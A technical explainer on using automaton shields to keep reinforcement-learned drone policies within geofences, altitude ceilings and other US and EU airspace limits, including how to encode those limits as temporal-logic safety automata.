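# Automaton shields that keep learned drone policies inside geofences and airspace limits

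## Learned drone policies, geofences and shields explained

An automaton shield is a small program that checks each action of a drone's learned policy and blocks those that could carry the drone out of its permitted airspace. Engineers compute the shield from a formal statement of the limits, such as no-fly zones, altitude ceilings and corridors, together with a model of how the drone moves. They add it because it is simple enough for someone to check, whereas the policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it will stay within a boundary. Nobody seems to have published a flight test in which such a shield enforced real airspace rules on a learned policy. The existing evidence covers only parts of the problem and comes from work on automata in mission planning, related safety filters on small drones, and geofence switches in simulation.

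### The layers of a drone's control

A drone's control system has several layers, each of which turns a coarse command into a finer one. The top layer is a mission plan, a set of places to visit. A planner or a policy turns the next place into a path or a stream of short-term commands, and the autopilot, the conventional flight software, turns those into motor commands. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, an estimator first uses sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in the air). A controller then compares that estimate with a setpoint, the target value from the layer above, and outputs a correction. The position controller, for example, converts a desired position into a desired attitude and thrust, because an ordinary quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moves sideways by tilting. Finally, a mixer translates forces into commands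 for the individual motors.

A learned policy is a function from what the drone observes to an action, and it can enter this stack at almost any level. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* lists the commands that the autopilot accepts from an outside program. The main ones for a quadrotor are these:

| What the policy outputs | What the autopilot still controls | Estimate the autopilot requires |
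|---|---|---|
| Position | Position, velocity, attitude, rotation | Position |
| Velocity | Velocity, attitude, rotation | Velocity |
| Attitude and thrust | Attitude, rotation | Attitude |
| Body rates (speed of rotation about each axis) and thrust | Rotation | Angular velocity |
| Motor commands | Nothing | None |

The last column matters for enforcing a fence because a shield needs the drone's position to keep it inside a boundary, and a policy that drives the motors directly can fly without the autopilot having that position.

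Work on navigation and path planning mostly sits in the upper rows, according to the literature survey in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026). The policy in *GustPilot* (2026), which steers a quadrotor through gates in wind, outputs a velocity up to a fixed maximum and leaves direct compensation for gusts to the controller beneath it. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained otherwise identical policies to output velocities, body rates with total thrust, or the thrust of each rotor. The body-rate policies flew much more agile manoeuvres than the velocity policies and transferred better from simulation to a real drone than the rotor-level policies. One of the body-rate policies flew a real drone at over 45 km/h. A shield designer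 would probably still prefer velocity commands, because a velocity translates almost directly into where the drone will be a moment later.

In *VLN on the Fly*, Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) built a drone that runs everything on board, from perception to motor control. A vision-language model finds the region of the camera image that contains the target, such as a trash bin. A depth reading turns that region into a goal in space, a conventional planner draws a path to it, and RAPTOR, a learned policy with only 2,084 parameters, drives the motors. (RAPTOR is also one of two experimental modules in PX4's *Neural Network Control*, so a learned policy can now run inside a standard autopilot.) The drone reached its target in 13 of 15 indoor flights. A supervisor, a small finite-state machine, sits between the vision-language model and the planner. It accepts a goal only if the goal lies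 within set distances of the take-off point along each axis, and it releases a path only if the planner finds it feasible on a map of nearby obstacles. The supervisor resembles a shield, but it checks only the goal against the limits of the permitted volume, not the drone's motion on the way there. In those 15 flights the drone strayed from its planned path by about 33 cm on average, so a goal just inside the permitted volume could still put the drone outside it.

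### Reinforcement learning and the limits of penalties

Most policies of this kind are trained by reinforcement learning. At each time step the world is in some state, which for a drone might include its position, velocity and remaining battery. The policy picks an action. The world then moves to a new state (the transition), with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the learner receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formula for the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

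Subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the drone leaves the fence discourages such a policy from leaving but doesn't guarantee that it stays inside. In the formula above, the penalty is one finite term in a sum, and the learner maximises the average of that sum. Kaufmann and colleagues used a penalty of 500 for hitting the ground and a discount factor of 0.98. If a designer used the same numbers for a fence, a shortcut that earned 10 extra points but had a one in a hundred chance of a breach would lose 5 points on average to the penalty, so the policy that maximises return would take it. If the breach lay a hundred steps ahead, discounting would shrink the 500 to about 66. With a bigger penalty, the shortcut would have to earn more to be worth the risk, but the network has still learned from a finite sample of situations and may misjudge a new one. The learner also has to try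 actions during training to find out that they are bad.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, demonstrates the problem with a small simulation. A drone delivers a package across a grid with buildings in it, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. Although the reward function penalised crashes, the unshielded learner settled on the shortest and narrowest route, between the buildings, where the risk of a collision was relatively high. With a shield that tolerated no risk, the learner took the long way round and earned a lower final reward.

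### Geofences, ceilings, corridors and safety rules

A geofence is a virtual boundary for a vehicle. A keep-in geofence encloses the region that a drone must not leave, and a keep-out geofence encloses one that it must not enter. Stevens and Atkins, in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, define each as a polygon on the map with a minimum and a maximum altitude. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls the pair a "dual geofence" and cites the manufacturer DJI as a user of keep-out fences. Autopilots also offer simpler shapes. The basic fence described in PX4's *Geofence* is a cylinder around the home position, and a drone that breaches it will commonly fly back to a safe location. If an operator sets several keep-in fences, ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, confines the vehicle to the area where they all overlap, according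 to its guide *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*.

An altitude ceiling is the greatest permitted height above a stated reference, such as sea level or the ground. The reference matters because a drone that holds a constant height above sea level can break a ceiling measured from the ground if the terrain drops beneath it. A corridor is a bounded volume that a drone may fly along, sometimes only in one direction or at set times. Its shape is that of a long keep-in fence, but a direction rule is harder to check because a single position fix cannot show which way the drone is flying.

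All of these limits are what computer scientists call safety rules. Whenever a drone breaks a safety rule, the record of events up to some moment proves it, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. "Never fly above 120 metres" is a safety rule that can be checked from the current height alone. "A drone that enters the corridor at the west end must not leave by the west end" is also a safety rule, but checking it requires remembering where the drone entered. A safety automaton can store that information. It is a finite state machine that reads events one at a time and moves to an error state once the rule is broken. "The drone eventually delivers its package" is not a safety rule, because a drone that has not yet delivered its package might still do so. Adding a 30-minute deadline makes it a safety rule.

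### A drone flying fast towards a fence

A safety automaton alone only detects that the drone has crossed the boundary, which is too late for a fast drone. Suppose a drone flies straight at a fence at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stevens and Atkins give the stopping distance as V²/(2a), where V is speed and a is deceleration, so this drone needs 22.5 metres to stop. At 20 metres from the fence it has broken no rule, but every action available to it ends in a breach. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls states like this one "dangerous", meaning that the environment can force a violation whatever the drone does.

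A shield keeps the drone out of dangerous states as well as forbidden ones. For example, suppose the shield checks the policy's action every half second. At 35 metres from the fence, the policy proposes holding the drone's speed at 15 metres per second. Half a second later the drone would be 27.5 metres away and would need 22.5 metres to stop, so the shield allows the action. If the policy had proposed full acceleration, the drone would have ended up about 27 metres away at 17.5 metres per second, needing nearly 31 metres to stop, and the shield would have blocked the action. At 27.5 metres the policy again proposes holding speed, but this would leave the drone 20 metres from the fence and still needing 22.5 metres to stop. The shield brakes instead, and the drone stops 5 metres short of the fence. If the policy had turned the drone away early enough, the shield would not have intervened.

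Some systems without an automaton use the same arithmetic. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe NASA's Safeguard, a separate box that monitors a drone's position and surrounds each limit with further boundaries. One of these boundaries lies as far from the limit as the drone could travel after losing all motor power. If the drone reaches it, Safeguard can signal for the motors to be cut, and the drone should come down before the limit. A shield intervenes more gently because it can choose from all the drone's actions, but it needs a fuller model to do so.

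### From hardware circuits to reinforcement learning

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield for hardware designs too complex to verify in full, not for robots. The shield is a small, automatically generated component that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. It must meet two requirements. Correctness means that the design and shield together always satisfy the rules, and minimum interference means that the shield changes the design's output only when it must and as little as possible. The paper's main example is a traffic light controller at a crossing. The shield needs no memory to prevent both roads from having green at once, but it needs an automaton to track earlier lights and ensure that both roads have red before green passes from one to the other.

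Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs either stopped the program at a violation or delayed its actions until they were shown to be harmless. Bloem and colleagues ruled out both because a circuit must produce an output at every step. A drone in flight faces a similar constraint.

In the traffic light example, the shield can rewrite the same signals that the rules govern, so a corrected signal fixes the problem at once. An airspace rule, by contrast, governs the drone's position, and the shield can rewrite only the drone's commands, so it also needs a model of how commands affect position. When Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, they added an abstraction, which is a finite model that includes every behaviour the real system can show. They combined it with the safety automaton and solved a game against the environment to find which actions are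 safe in which states. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. The resulting shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions (a preemptive shield) or overwrite an unsafe choice (a post-posed shield). It works during training and has to stay on afterwards, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions even when the learner is punished for every action that the shield overrules.

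*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* traces shielding back to the supervisory control theory of the 1980s, in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of a lower one. Its running example is a delivery drone, represented as a token on a grid, that must avoid buildings and another drone. The demonstrations therefore support the general method but do not address geofences or airspace limits.

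### The guarantee is relative to a model

A shield is proven to enforce its rule only as long as the real system behaves in a way the abstraction allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the shield wins if the safety automaton never reaches its error state, or if the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The second condition is reasonable because nobody can compute a defence against behaviour that the model leaves out, but it means the proof guarantees nothing once such behaviour occurs. The proof also doesn't cover errors in the shield's inputs. If the satellite receiver places the drone ten metres from where it is, the shield will apply the rule to the wrong position.

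In the example of the drone at the fence, a small error in the assumed braking is enough to cause a breach. The shield assumed braking at 5 metres per second squared and began to brake 27.5 metres from the fence. If a tailwind or a heavy package cuts actual braking to 4, the stopping distance grows to just over 28 metres. The drone then crosses the line by about 60 centimetres, even though the shield works exactly as its designers proved it would. Assuming 4 from the start would have prevented this breach, but the shield would then have stopped the drone from holding its speed at 35 metres, even on calm days.

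## Identifying the airspace limits a drone must obey

The braking example used a straight fence in a known place, but real airspace limits come from several authorities, and some change overnight. Someone therefore has to list the limits that apply to a flight before computing a shield for it. For each limit, the list needs a shape on the map with a floor and a ceiling, the reference level for its heights, the times when it applies, any exemptions, how much notice the authority gives before changing it, and the official source of the data. If the active times are missing, the shield has to keep the drone out day and night, even when the limit doesn't apply.

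The limits a drone must obey also depend on the legal category of its flight. In the United States, most commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds come under Part 107, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Recreational flyers have separate conditions, and companies that deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight need an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Section 4. Airspace Access for UAS*. The European Union sorts flights by risk in its Implementing Regulation 2019/947. Flights in the lowest-risk group, the open category, need no prior authorisation if they stay within fixed limits.

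### The general ceiling and its exceptions near structures

Under Part 107, a drone may fly no higher than 400 feet (about 122 metres) above ground level. The regulation, quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.51 Operating limitations for small unmanned aircraft*, makes an exception for a drone that stays within a 400-foot radius of a structure and no more than 400 feet above its top. The ceiling beside a 300-foot tower is therefore 700 feet. The permitted space is a layer that follows the terrain, with a cylinder rising from it around each structure. The exception applies in uncontrolled Class G airspace and in Class E, the least restrictive controlled class that drones normally encounter. Elsewhere the pilot needs an authorisation, according to the FAA's answer to *If I operate my drone within 400 Ft. radius*.

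The EU's open category limits drones to 120 metres from the closest point of the Earth's surface. Its exception for tall obstacles is much narrower than the American one. A drone within 50 metres of an artificial obstacle taller than 105 metres may fly up to 15 metres above the obstacle, but only if whoever is responsible for the obstacle requests it. At a 150-metre mast, the ceiling is 165 metres under the European rule and about 272 metres under the American one.

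The European rule also measures distance to the "closest point" of the ground, which can be sideways to a hillside, whereas American operators usually measure height straight down. Above a 45-degree slope, a drone 120 metres from the nearest ground is about 170 metres above the ground directly beneath it. A shield designer can satisfy both rules by using a vertical limit of 120 metres everywhere, because the nearest ground is never farther away than the ground directly below. This limit rules out some permitted airspace over steep terrain.

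If the designer leaves a tower out of the structure exceptions, the shield enforces a lower ceiling than it has to, and the drone may be unable to inspect the top. Leaving out a restriction, however, may let the drone break the law. The designer can therefore add exemptions when a mission needs them, but the list of restrictions has to be complete from the start.

### Converting a ceiling above ground into one above sea level

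A shield that enforces a ceiling measured from the ground needs terrain height data. If the ground along a one-kilometre route falls steadily from 300 to 240 metres above sea level, a limit of 120 metres above ground falls from 420 to 360 metres above sea level. A drone that stays at 405 metres above sea level starts 105 metres above the ground and reaches the ceiling after flying 250 metres. By the end of the route it is 165 metres above the ground, 45 metres over the limit.

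A finite model cannot store a separate ceiling for every point, so the designer divides the route into cells and gives each cell one ceiling. To be safe, that ceiling has to come from the lowest ground in the cell:

| Distance along the route | Ground above sea level | Ceiling above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–250 m | 300–285 m | 405 m |
| 250–500 m | 285–270 m | 390 m |
| 500–750 m | 270–255 m | 375 m |
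| 750–1,000 m | 255–240 m | 360 m |

The drone loses 15 metres of legal height at the uphill end of each cell. If one cell covered the whole route, the ceiling would be 360 metres throughout, only 60 metres above the take-off point. Cells 50 metres long would reduce the loss to 3 metres, but the model would need five times as many cells.

Each step down in the ceiling also limits how far a drone flying downhill can go before it descends. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and can descend at 3 metres per second, it needs five seconds to descend 15 metres, so it must start descending 75 metres before a cell whose ceiling is 15 metres lower.

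The terrain data can be wrong too. If the map may overstate the ground's height by 5 metres, every ceiling should come down by 5 metres. Some elevation maps record treetops and roofs instead of bare ground, so over a forest 20 metres tall they would put the ceiling 20 metres too high.

The drone's own height reading needs the same care. Many autopilots measure height from the take-off point. On this route, a limit of 120 metres above take-off would let the drone fly 180 metres above the ground at the far end. Satellite positioning calculates height above an ellipsoid, a smooth approximation of the Earth's shape. In much of the continental United States, the ellipsoid is roughly 30 metres above sea level, so a drone 390 metres above sea level would have an ellipsoid height of about 360 metres. If a shield compared that height with a ceiling of 360 metres above sea level, it would miss a 30-metre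 breach. Many receivers correct for the difference, so the engineer has to find out which height the autopilot passes on. When American drones broadcast their identity and position by radio (Remote ID), the message gives geometric altitude, not height above ground.

### Controlled airspace and its lower ceilings

Near many airports, a drone needs permission from air traffic control even to fly below the general ceiling. The eCFR's *§ 107.41 Operation in certain airspace* requires small drones to have prior authorisation in Class B, C and D airspace and in the surface area of Class E airspace around an airport. FAA facility maps divide this airspace into a grid and give each cell an altitude. According to the FAA's *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, that altitude is the highest the agency can approve without further coordination with the local controllers. Pilots get these approvals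 almost immediately through LAANC, an automated authorisation system, and Part 107 pilots can request a higher altitude, up to 400 feet above ground.

The facility map alone does not give a shield the ceilings it must enforce. A cell marked 200 feet means that the FAA can readily approve a flight at that height, but the ceiling in that cell is zero until it does. The shield therefore needs the authorisation itself, with its area, altitude and start and end times. The map alone is useful earlier, when the operator chooses a route.

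### Temporary restrictions

On 16 October 2026 the FAA announced a restriction on unauthorised drones along the border with Mexico. It covers a strip extending one nautical mile (1,852 metres) north of the border, from the surface to 400 feet above ground (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). In El Paso, the strip includes San Jacinto Plaza, the Sun Bowl stadium and most of the local University of Texas campus (Gallegos, 2026, *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*).

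The strip's shape is easy to compute, although the border at El Paso follows a winding river. A designer who approximates the strip with straight edges should err to the north so that no part of it is left out. News reports are less clear about the dates. Ryan described the restriction as effective immediately and noted that the announcement gave no end date. *Por seguridad, EU anuncia restricción de drones en su frontera con México* (Ramirez, 2026) gave its term as 19 October 2026 to 19 October 2027, citing an FAA notice. A shield should take such dates from the official notice to pilots (NOTAM) and the boundary from the FAA's UAS Data Delivery System, which the agency said the NOTAM would link to.

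Operators who need to fly inside the strip must request approval from US Customs and Border Protection at least 48 hours ahead. Ramirez reported that the request must include the operator's name and FAA certificates, the time and place of the flight, and the drone's model, serial number and Remote ID. Emergency services have a faster process. If a photographer wants to film the Sun Bowl but has no approval, the permitted volume is empty and the shield should prevent take-off.

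Some restrictions come without warning. In February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, according to The War Zone's *Claims Swirl Around Government’s Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026), but CKOM, a Canadian news outlet, later reported that the closure lasted only several hours. A shield using the previous day's data would have missed the closure, while one that stored the original notice and never checked again would have kept drones grounded for more than a week after the airspace reopened. Operators therefore need to refresh the data before each flight and be able to update it during flight.

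An FAA notice from 16 January 2026 is harder to handle. It barred drones within 3,000 feet laterally and 1,000 feet vertically of Department of Homeland Security facilities and "mobile assets", including ground vehicles and their escorts (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). The restricted zone is a cylinder, but nobody outside the government knows where its centre is. The notice gave no coordinates, activation times or expiry date (Commercial UAV News, 2026), and the FAA cannot show the restriction on airspace apps without revealing the positions of federal agents (DroneXL, 2026).

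### The FAA's proposal for critical sites

In May 2026, the FAA proposed letting owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as refineries, power stations and state prisons, request longer-lasting drone restrictions (FAA, 2026). The agency assumed in its cost estimate that more than 9,000 sites would obtain a restriction. According to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026), the public had until 5 August to comment.

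The proposed geometry would suit a shield well. A restriction could not extend beyond the site's property line, and its ceiling could not normally exceed 400 feet above ground. If the site's tallest component were higher than 300 feet, the ceiling could rise to that component's height plus 100 feet, rounded up to the next 50. A refinery with a 330-foot chimney could therefore have a ceiling of 450 feet across the whole site. The restriction would apply around the clock, either all year or for up to 290 consecutive days, and would expire after at most five years unless renewed. The FAA would normally publish each restriction for at least 30 days of comment before it took effect.

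The ceiling matters because Part 107 would let a drone fly up to 730 feet near the same chimney if no other restriction applied. Between 450 and 730 feet, the drone could cross the site above the restricted volume. A cautious designer might still extend the keep-out zone upwards, since a drone that lost power there would fall into the restricted volume.

Whether a shield should treat the site as a keep-out zone depends on who operates the drone. Under a standard restriction, a certificated Part 107 pilot could still fly across it if the drone broadcast Remote ID and took the "shortest amount of time practicable", and the pilot notified the site in advance. A fact sheet, FAA (2026), describes a stricter special restriction that would keep out every drone without express approval from the agency and the site operator. Ryan reported that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, welcomed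 the proposal because of unauthorised flights over chemical plants. AUVSI, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, wanted the final rule to preserve workable access for legitimate work such as inspection and farming. If the FAA narrowed that access, many sites that a certificated pilot could have flown across would become keep-out zones.

### Geographical zones in the European Union

European countries set most of their local limits through geographical zones. Under Article 15 of Regulation 2019/947, each member state may define these zones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. A state can prohibit flights in a zone, require authorisation, or admit only drones with certain equipment, such as Remote ID or geo-awareness functions that warn the pilot about nearby limits. It can also relax some of the open category's requirements inside a zone. In U-space airspace, drones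 must use digital traffic services.

A designer cannot treat every shape on a European map as a no-fly zone, because the same polygon might exclude all drones in one country and only those above a certain weight in another. The regulation requires states to publish their zones, with periods of validity, in a common digital format. One such standard, ED-269 from the aviation standards body EUROCAE, represents a zone as a polygon or circle with lower and upper limits, each with its own height reference. An upper limit of 120 metres may be measured from the ground in one zone and from sea level in another, so a program that discards the reference field will misinterpret one of them.

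Operators who want to exceed the open category's limits usually move to the specific category, where they must either get an operational authorisation or declare that they follow a standard scenario. In this category, the operator's documents define the volume in which the drone may fly, so the shield must enforce a keep-in fence as well as the zones on the public map.

### Part 108 and flight beyond visual line of sight

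A similar keep-in fence may become routine in the United States under Part 108, the FAA's planned rule for flight beyond the pilot's sight. The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the agency sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 and that its content was not yet public. The review was still under way on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, so engineers have only the proposal to design against.

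Under the proposal, operators would fly at or below 400 feet above ground and would need FAA approval for the areas where they plan to fly, including the boundaries, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NAAA, the US trade association for agricultural aviation, says the exception for structures would apply only in Class G airspace. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the proposal also covers third-party services such as drone traffic management, whose providers would come under a companion rule, Part 146.

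DroneDeploy, a drone software company, objected to the requirement that operators define their area by geographic coordinates. Existing waivers can describe an area by its characteristics, such as any solar farm with controlled access, and the company argued that applying separately for each place would be burdensome. This is a fair complaint for an operator with hundreds of sites. But a shield needs coordinates either way, because it cannot test whether a point lies inside "any solar farm" until somebody has drawn the farm's boundary. If the FAA accepted the objection, operators would have to draw that boundary when preparing each flight instead of when applying.

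### The limits side by side

The table below lists the entries a shield would need for each limit. The rows for critical sites and Part 108 are based on the proposals.

| Limit | Shape | Height reference | Active times | Exemptions or permission | Notice before changes | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US general ceiling | Layer up to 400 ft | Ground | Always | Near structures; FAA waiver | Normally a public rulemaking | Regulation; terrain and structure data |
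| US controlled airspace | Airspace boundary with a grid of ceilings | Ground, for the grid | Mostly continuous; some areas follow tower hours | Air traffic control authorisation | Map updates | Facility maps; the authorisation |
| US–Mexico border strip | One nautical mile wide, surface to 400 ft | Ground | 19 Oct 2026 to 19 Oct 2027 | Border agency approval, requested 48 hours ahead | Three days or less | NOTAM; UAS Data Delivery System |
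| US critical sites | Property outline, up to 400 ft or a higher site ceiling | Ground | All year, or up to 290 days | Certificated operators in transit; special sites need approval | Normally at least 30 days | Federal Register; FAA website |
| Part 108 flight area | Operator's approved boundary, up to 400 ft | Ground | As approved | Near structures in Class G | Depends on the approval | The operator's approval |
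| EU open category | Layer up to 120 m | Closest point of the surface | Always | Tall obstacles, on request | Change to the regulation | Regulation; terrain and obstacle data |
| EU geographical zones | Polygon or circle with height limits | Stated for each zone | Stated for each zone | Set by each state | Varies by state | National digital zone data |

### Limits that depend on permission or judgement

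Most of these entries can be expressed as numbers once the data are available. If a flight needs permission, a person has to obtain it and enter the area, ceiling and times it covers. The shield should treat the airspace as closed until a valid record of that permission exists.

The shield has to track the time left in a drone's approval as well as the drone's position. A drone at the southern edge of the border strip, flying north at 15 metres per second, needs just over two minutes to leave the strip. If its approval ends at 15:00 and it is still at that edge at 14:59, it has not yet broken a rule but can no longer avoid breaking one.

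Other rules contain words that a program cannot evaluate, so the designer has to replace them with stricter numerical limits. "Shortest amount of time practicable" could become a limit of 60 seconds for a site that takes 40 seconds to cross. The duty to keep a drone in sight could become a maximum distance from the pilot, shorter in haze. The shield can enforce these limits, but the FAA may still disagree with the designer about what was practicable or visible.

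Right of way depends on other aircraft as well as on airspace boundaries. Under the Part 108 proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions that include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. The FAA reopened comments on these right-of-way rules in January 2026, so the final version may well differ. To apply such a rule, a drone would have to detect the other aircraft, check whether it is broadcasting and work out whether it is about to land, none of which it could learn from a list of airspace boundaries.

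A designer cannot set a stricter distance limit for the January notice about federal vehicles, because the vehicles' positions are not known. If a convoy drives into view, the pilot has to recognise it and move the drone away.

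## Writing airspace limits as a safety automaton

Once the limits are listed with numbers for their shapes, heights and times, the designer has to restate each one precisely enough for a program to check. Work on shields mostly uses linear temporal logic (LTL) for this, a notation for statements about a sequence of moments. The designer divides the flight into steps of, say, half a second and defines propositions that are true or false at each step, such as *zone* (the drone is inside a particular no-fly zone) and *high* (the drone is above its ceiling). LTL joins these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→), and adds operators for time. G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and X p means that p holds at the next step.

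### Zones and ceilings

The two simplest limits become very short formulas:

- Never enter the zone: G ¬zone
- Never exceed the ceiling: G ¬high

Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu's *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* uses the first form to keep teams of surveillance drones out of "restricted operating zones". It joins the zones with "or", as in G ¬(roz₁ ∨ roz₂ ∨ …), so one formula covers every zone on the map.

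Each proposition depends on a measurement, which signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, expresses as an inequality. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) expresses no-fly zones this way, as conditions of the form g(x) ≥ 0 on the drone's state x. For a ceiling of 120 metres, g would be 120 minus the height. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026), which applies the same logic to tracking other people's drones, also computes a "robustness degree", which measures by how much a flight satisfies a rule. Under the usual definition, a drone that peaked at 112 metres would satisfy the ceiling rule with a robustness of 8 metres. A safety automaton uses only whether each proposition is true, so if the designer wants the shield to behave differently above 110 metres, that height needs its own proposition.

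These formulas also check the drone's position only once per step, so they can miss violations between steps, and longer steps allow larger violations. In the road-network model of Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, a step lasts 60 seconds and neighbouring points on a road are 1.5 kilometres apart. The drone counts as inside a zone only when it is at a point inside the zone, so it could cross a zone one kilometre wide between two points and still satisfy the formula. For a shield with half-second steps and a top speed of 15 metres per second, the drone moves at most 7.5 metres between checks, and the designer can prevent missed violations by enlarging every zone by about 4 metres.

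### Corridors and time limits

The next two limits use the X operator:

- Enter the corridor only through its gate: G((¬corridor ∧ X corridor) → gate)
- Leave the restricted zone within two steps: G(roz → (X ¬roz ∨ XX ¬roz))

In the first formula, *gate* is a small volume just outside the corridor's entrance. The formula requires the drone to be in the gate at the step before it enters the corridor. Preventing the drone from leaving through a side wall would require a matching formula for the exit. Whenever the drone is in the restricted zone, the second formula requires it to be outside the zone in at least one of the next two steps.

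Both rules need some memory as well as the drone's current position. For the gate rule, one step is enough, and a designer who has already divided the airspace into cells can simply ban the moves that pass through a wall. The restricted zone is harder because two drones in the same cell, making the same move, can differ in whether they break the rule. The automaton has to count:

| Current state | If the drone is next outside the zone | If the drone is next inside the zone |
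|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | First step inside |
| First step inside | Outside | Second step inside |
| Second step inside | Outside | Error |
| Error | Error | Error |

If a drone starts outside the zone and then spends three steps inside it, the automaton moves from "Outside" to "First step inside", then to "Second step inside", and then to "Error".

The table also shows a loophole. A drone that repeatedly spends two steps inside and one outside never reaches the error state, although it spends two thirds of its time in the zone. This may be fine if the danger comes from loitering, but if the aim is to limit total exposure, the designer needs a different automaton, perhaps one that keeps the drone out for ten steps after each visit. The English sentence "leave within two steps" could mean either. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes the same difficulty with the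 Rules of the Air, the general regulations for aircraft. They run to some 15,000 words, and several passages have more than one reading, so formalising all of them would be impractical. The paper describes how Webster and colleagues translated a few of the rules, including one that aircraft near an aerodrome make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.

A plain geofence check depends only on the drone's position, while an automaton's check can also depend on where the drone came from, how long it has been there and what has happened since take-off. In a longer 2017 paper on shields for hardware, Bloem and colleagues measured how much memory this takes. Their shield for G ¬p (p must never happen) needed no latches, which are one-bit memory elements, and their shield for G(q → G ¬p) (p must never happen once q has happened) needed two. A designer could use the second pattern for an approval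 that expires, with q as the expiry and p as being in the zone.

In the opposite case, the drone must stay out of a zone until an approval arrives. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu list a pattern for avoidance, ¬q U p, where U stands for "until". It requires that q stay false until p happens, and also that p eventually happen. In their missions p might be a waypoint that the drone is going to visit anyway. But if p is an approval from an air traffic authority, the drone cannot make it happen, so a shield cannot enforce the formula. The designer should use the "weak until" operator, W, instead. The formula ¬zone W approved requires the drone to stay out until the approval arrives, or forever if none does.

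### Combining the rules

Each formula gives its own automaton. The shield has to use all of them at once, so the designer builds their product, an automaton that runs them in parallel. A state of the product consists of one state from each component, and the product is in error as soon as any component is.

Ten restricted zones, each with the three working states in the table above, give a product with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. If the zones don't overlap, the drone can only be in one of them at a time, so only 21 combinations are possible: one for being outside every zone, and two for each zone. A program that keeps only the reachable states will leave out the rest automatically.

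A single shield should enforce all the rules because they can interact. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Whenever its inlet valve opens or closes, the valve must also keep its new setting for three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, so their shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, a number that appears in neither rule. Similarly, suppose a drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, but the only exit it can reach in that time leads into an adjoining no-fly zone. Entering the restricted zone breaks no rule immediately, but the drone can then no longer avoid breaking one. The designer finds states like this by solving a safety game on the product of the rule automata and a model of the drone.

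### A zone that activates around the drone

The zones so far have been permanent, but an authority can also switch one on during a flight. The obvious formula for such a zone, G(active → ¬zone), requires the drone to be outside whenever the zone is active, which is not always possible. If the zone activates without notice when the drone is 200 metres inside the edge, the drone violates the formula at that step. At a top speed of 10 metres per second, it then needs at least 20 seconds to leave.

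The formula requires the drone to predict the future, because the drone must leave the area 20 seconds before every activation, even an unannounced one. Bloem's lecture slides, *Synthesis* (2020), distinguish rules that some sequence of events satisfies from rules that some system can follow. In his example, a system must issue a grant exactly when a request will arrive one step later. Many sequences of events satisfy this rule, but a system could follow it only by knowing future requests.

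Without knowing in advance when zones will activate, a shield can guarantee that the formula holds only if the drone starts outside every zone that might activate and never enters one. This is reasonable for a hospital helipad, but after the sudden closure over El Paso in February 2026, a designer there would have to treat the whole city as permanently closed, and the drone could never take off.

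The alternative is to write a grace period into the rule. Twenty seconds is enough only if the drone is already flying straight towards the edge at full speed. If it is flying directly away, and can brake and accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it takes two seconds to stop, two more to get back to full speed and another 20 to reach the edge, which makes 24 seconds or 48 half-second steps. Two formulas then describe the rule, where F[0,48] p means that p holds at some point within the next 48 steps:

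- A drone caught inside has 48 steps to leave: G(active → F[0,48](¬zone ∨ ¬active))
- A drone outside must not enter: G((active ∧ ¬zone) → X ¬zone)

If the drone can count on only 10 seconds' notice, then by the same arithmetic it can be no more than 60 metres inside the edge when heading inwards. The shield then has to restrict the drone before any activation, just as it makes a drone brake before reaching a fence.

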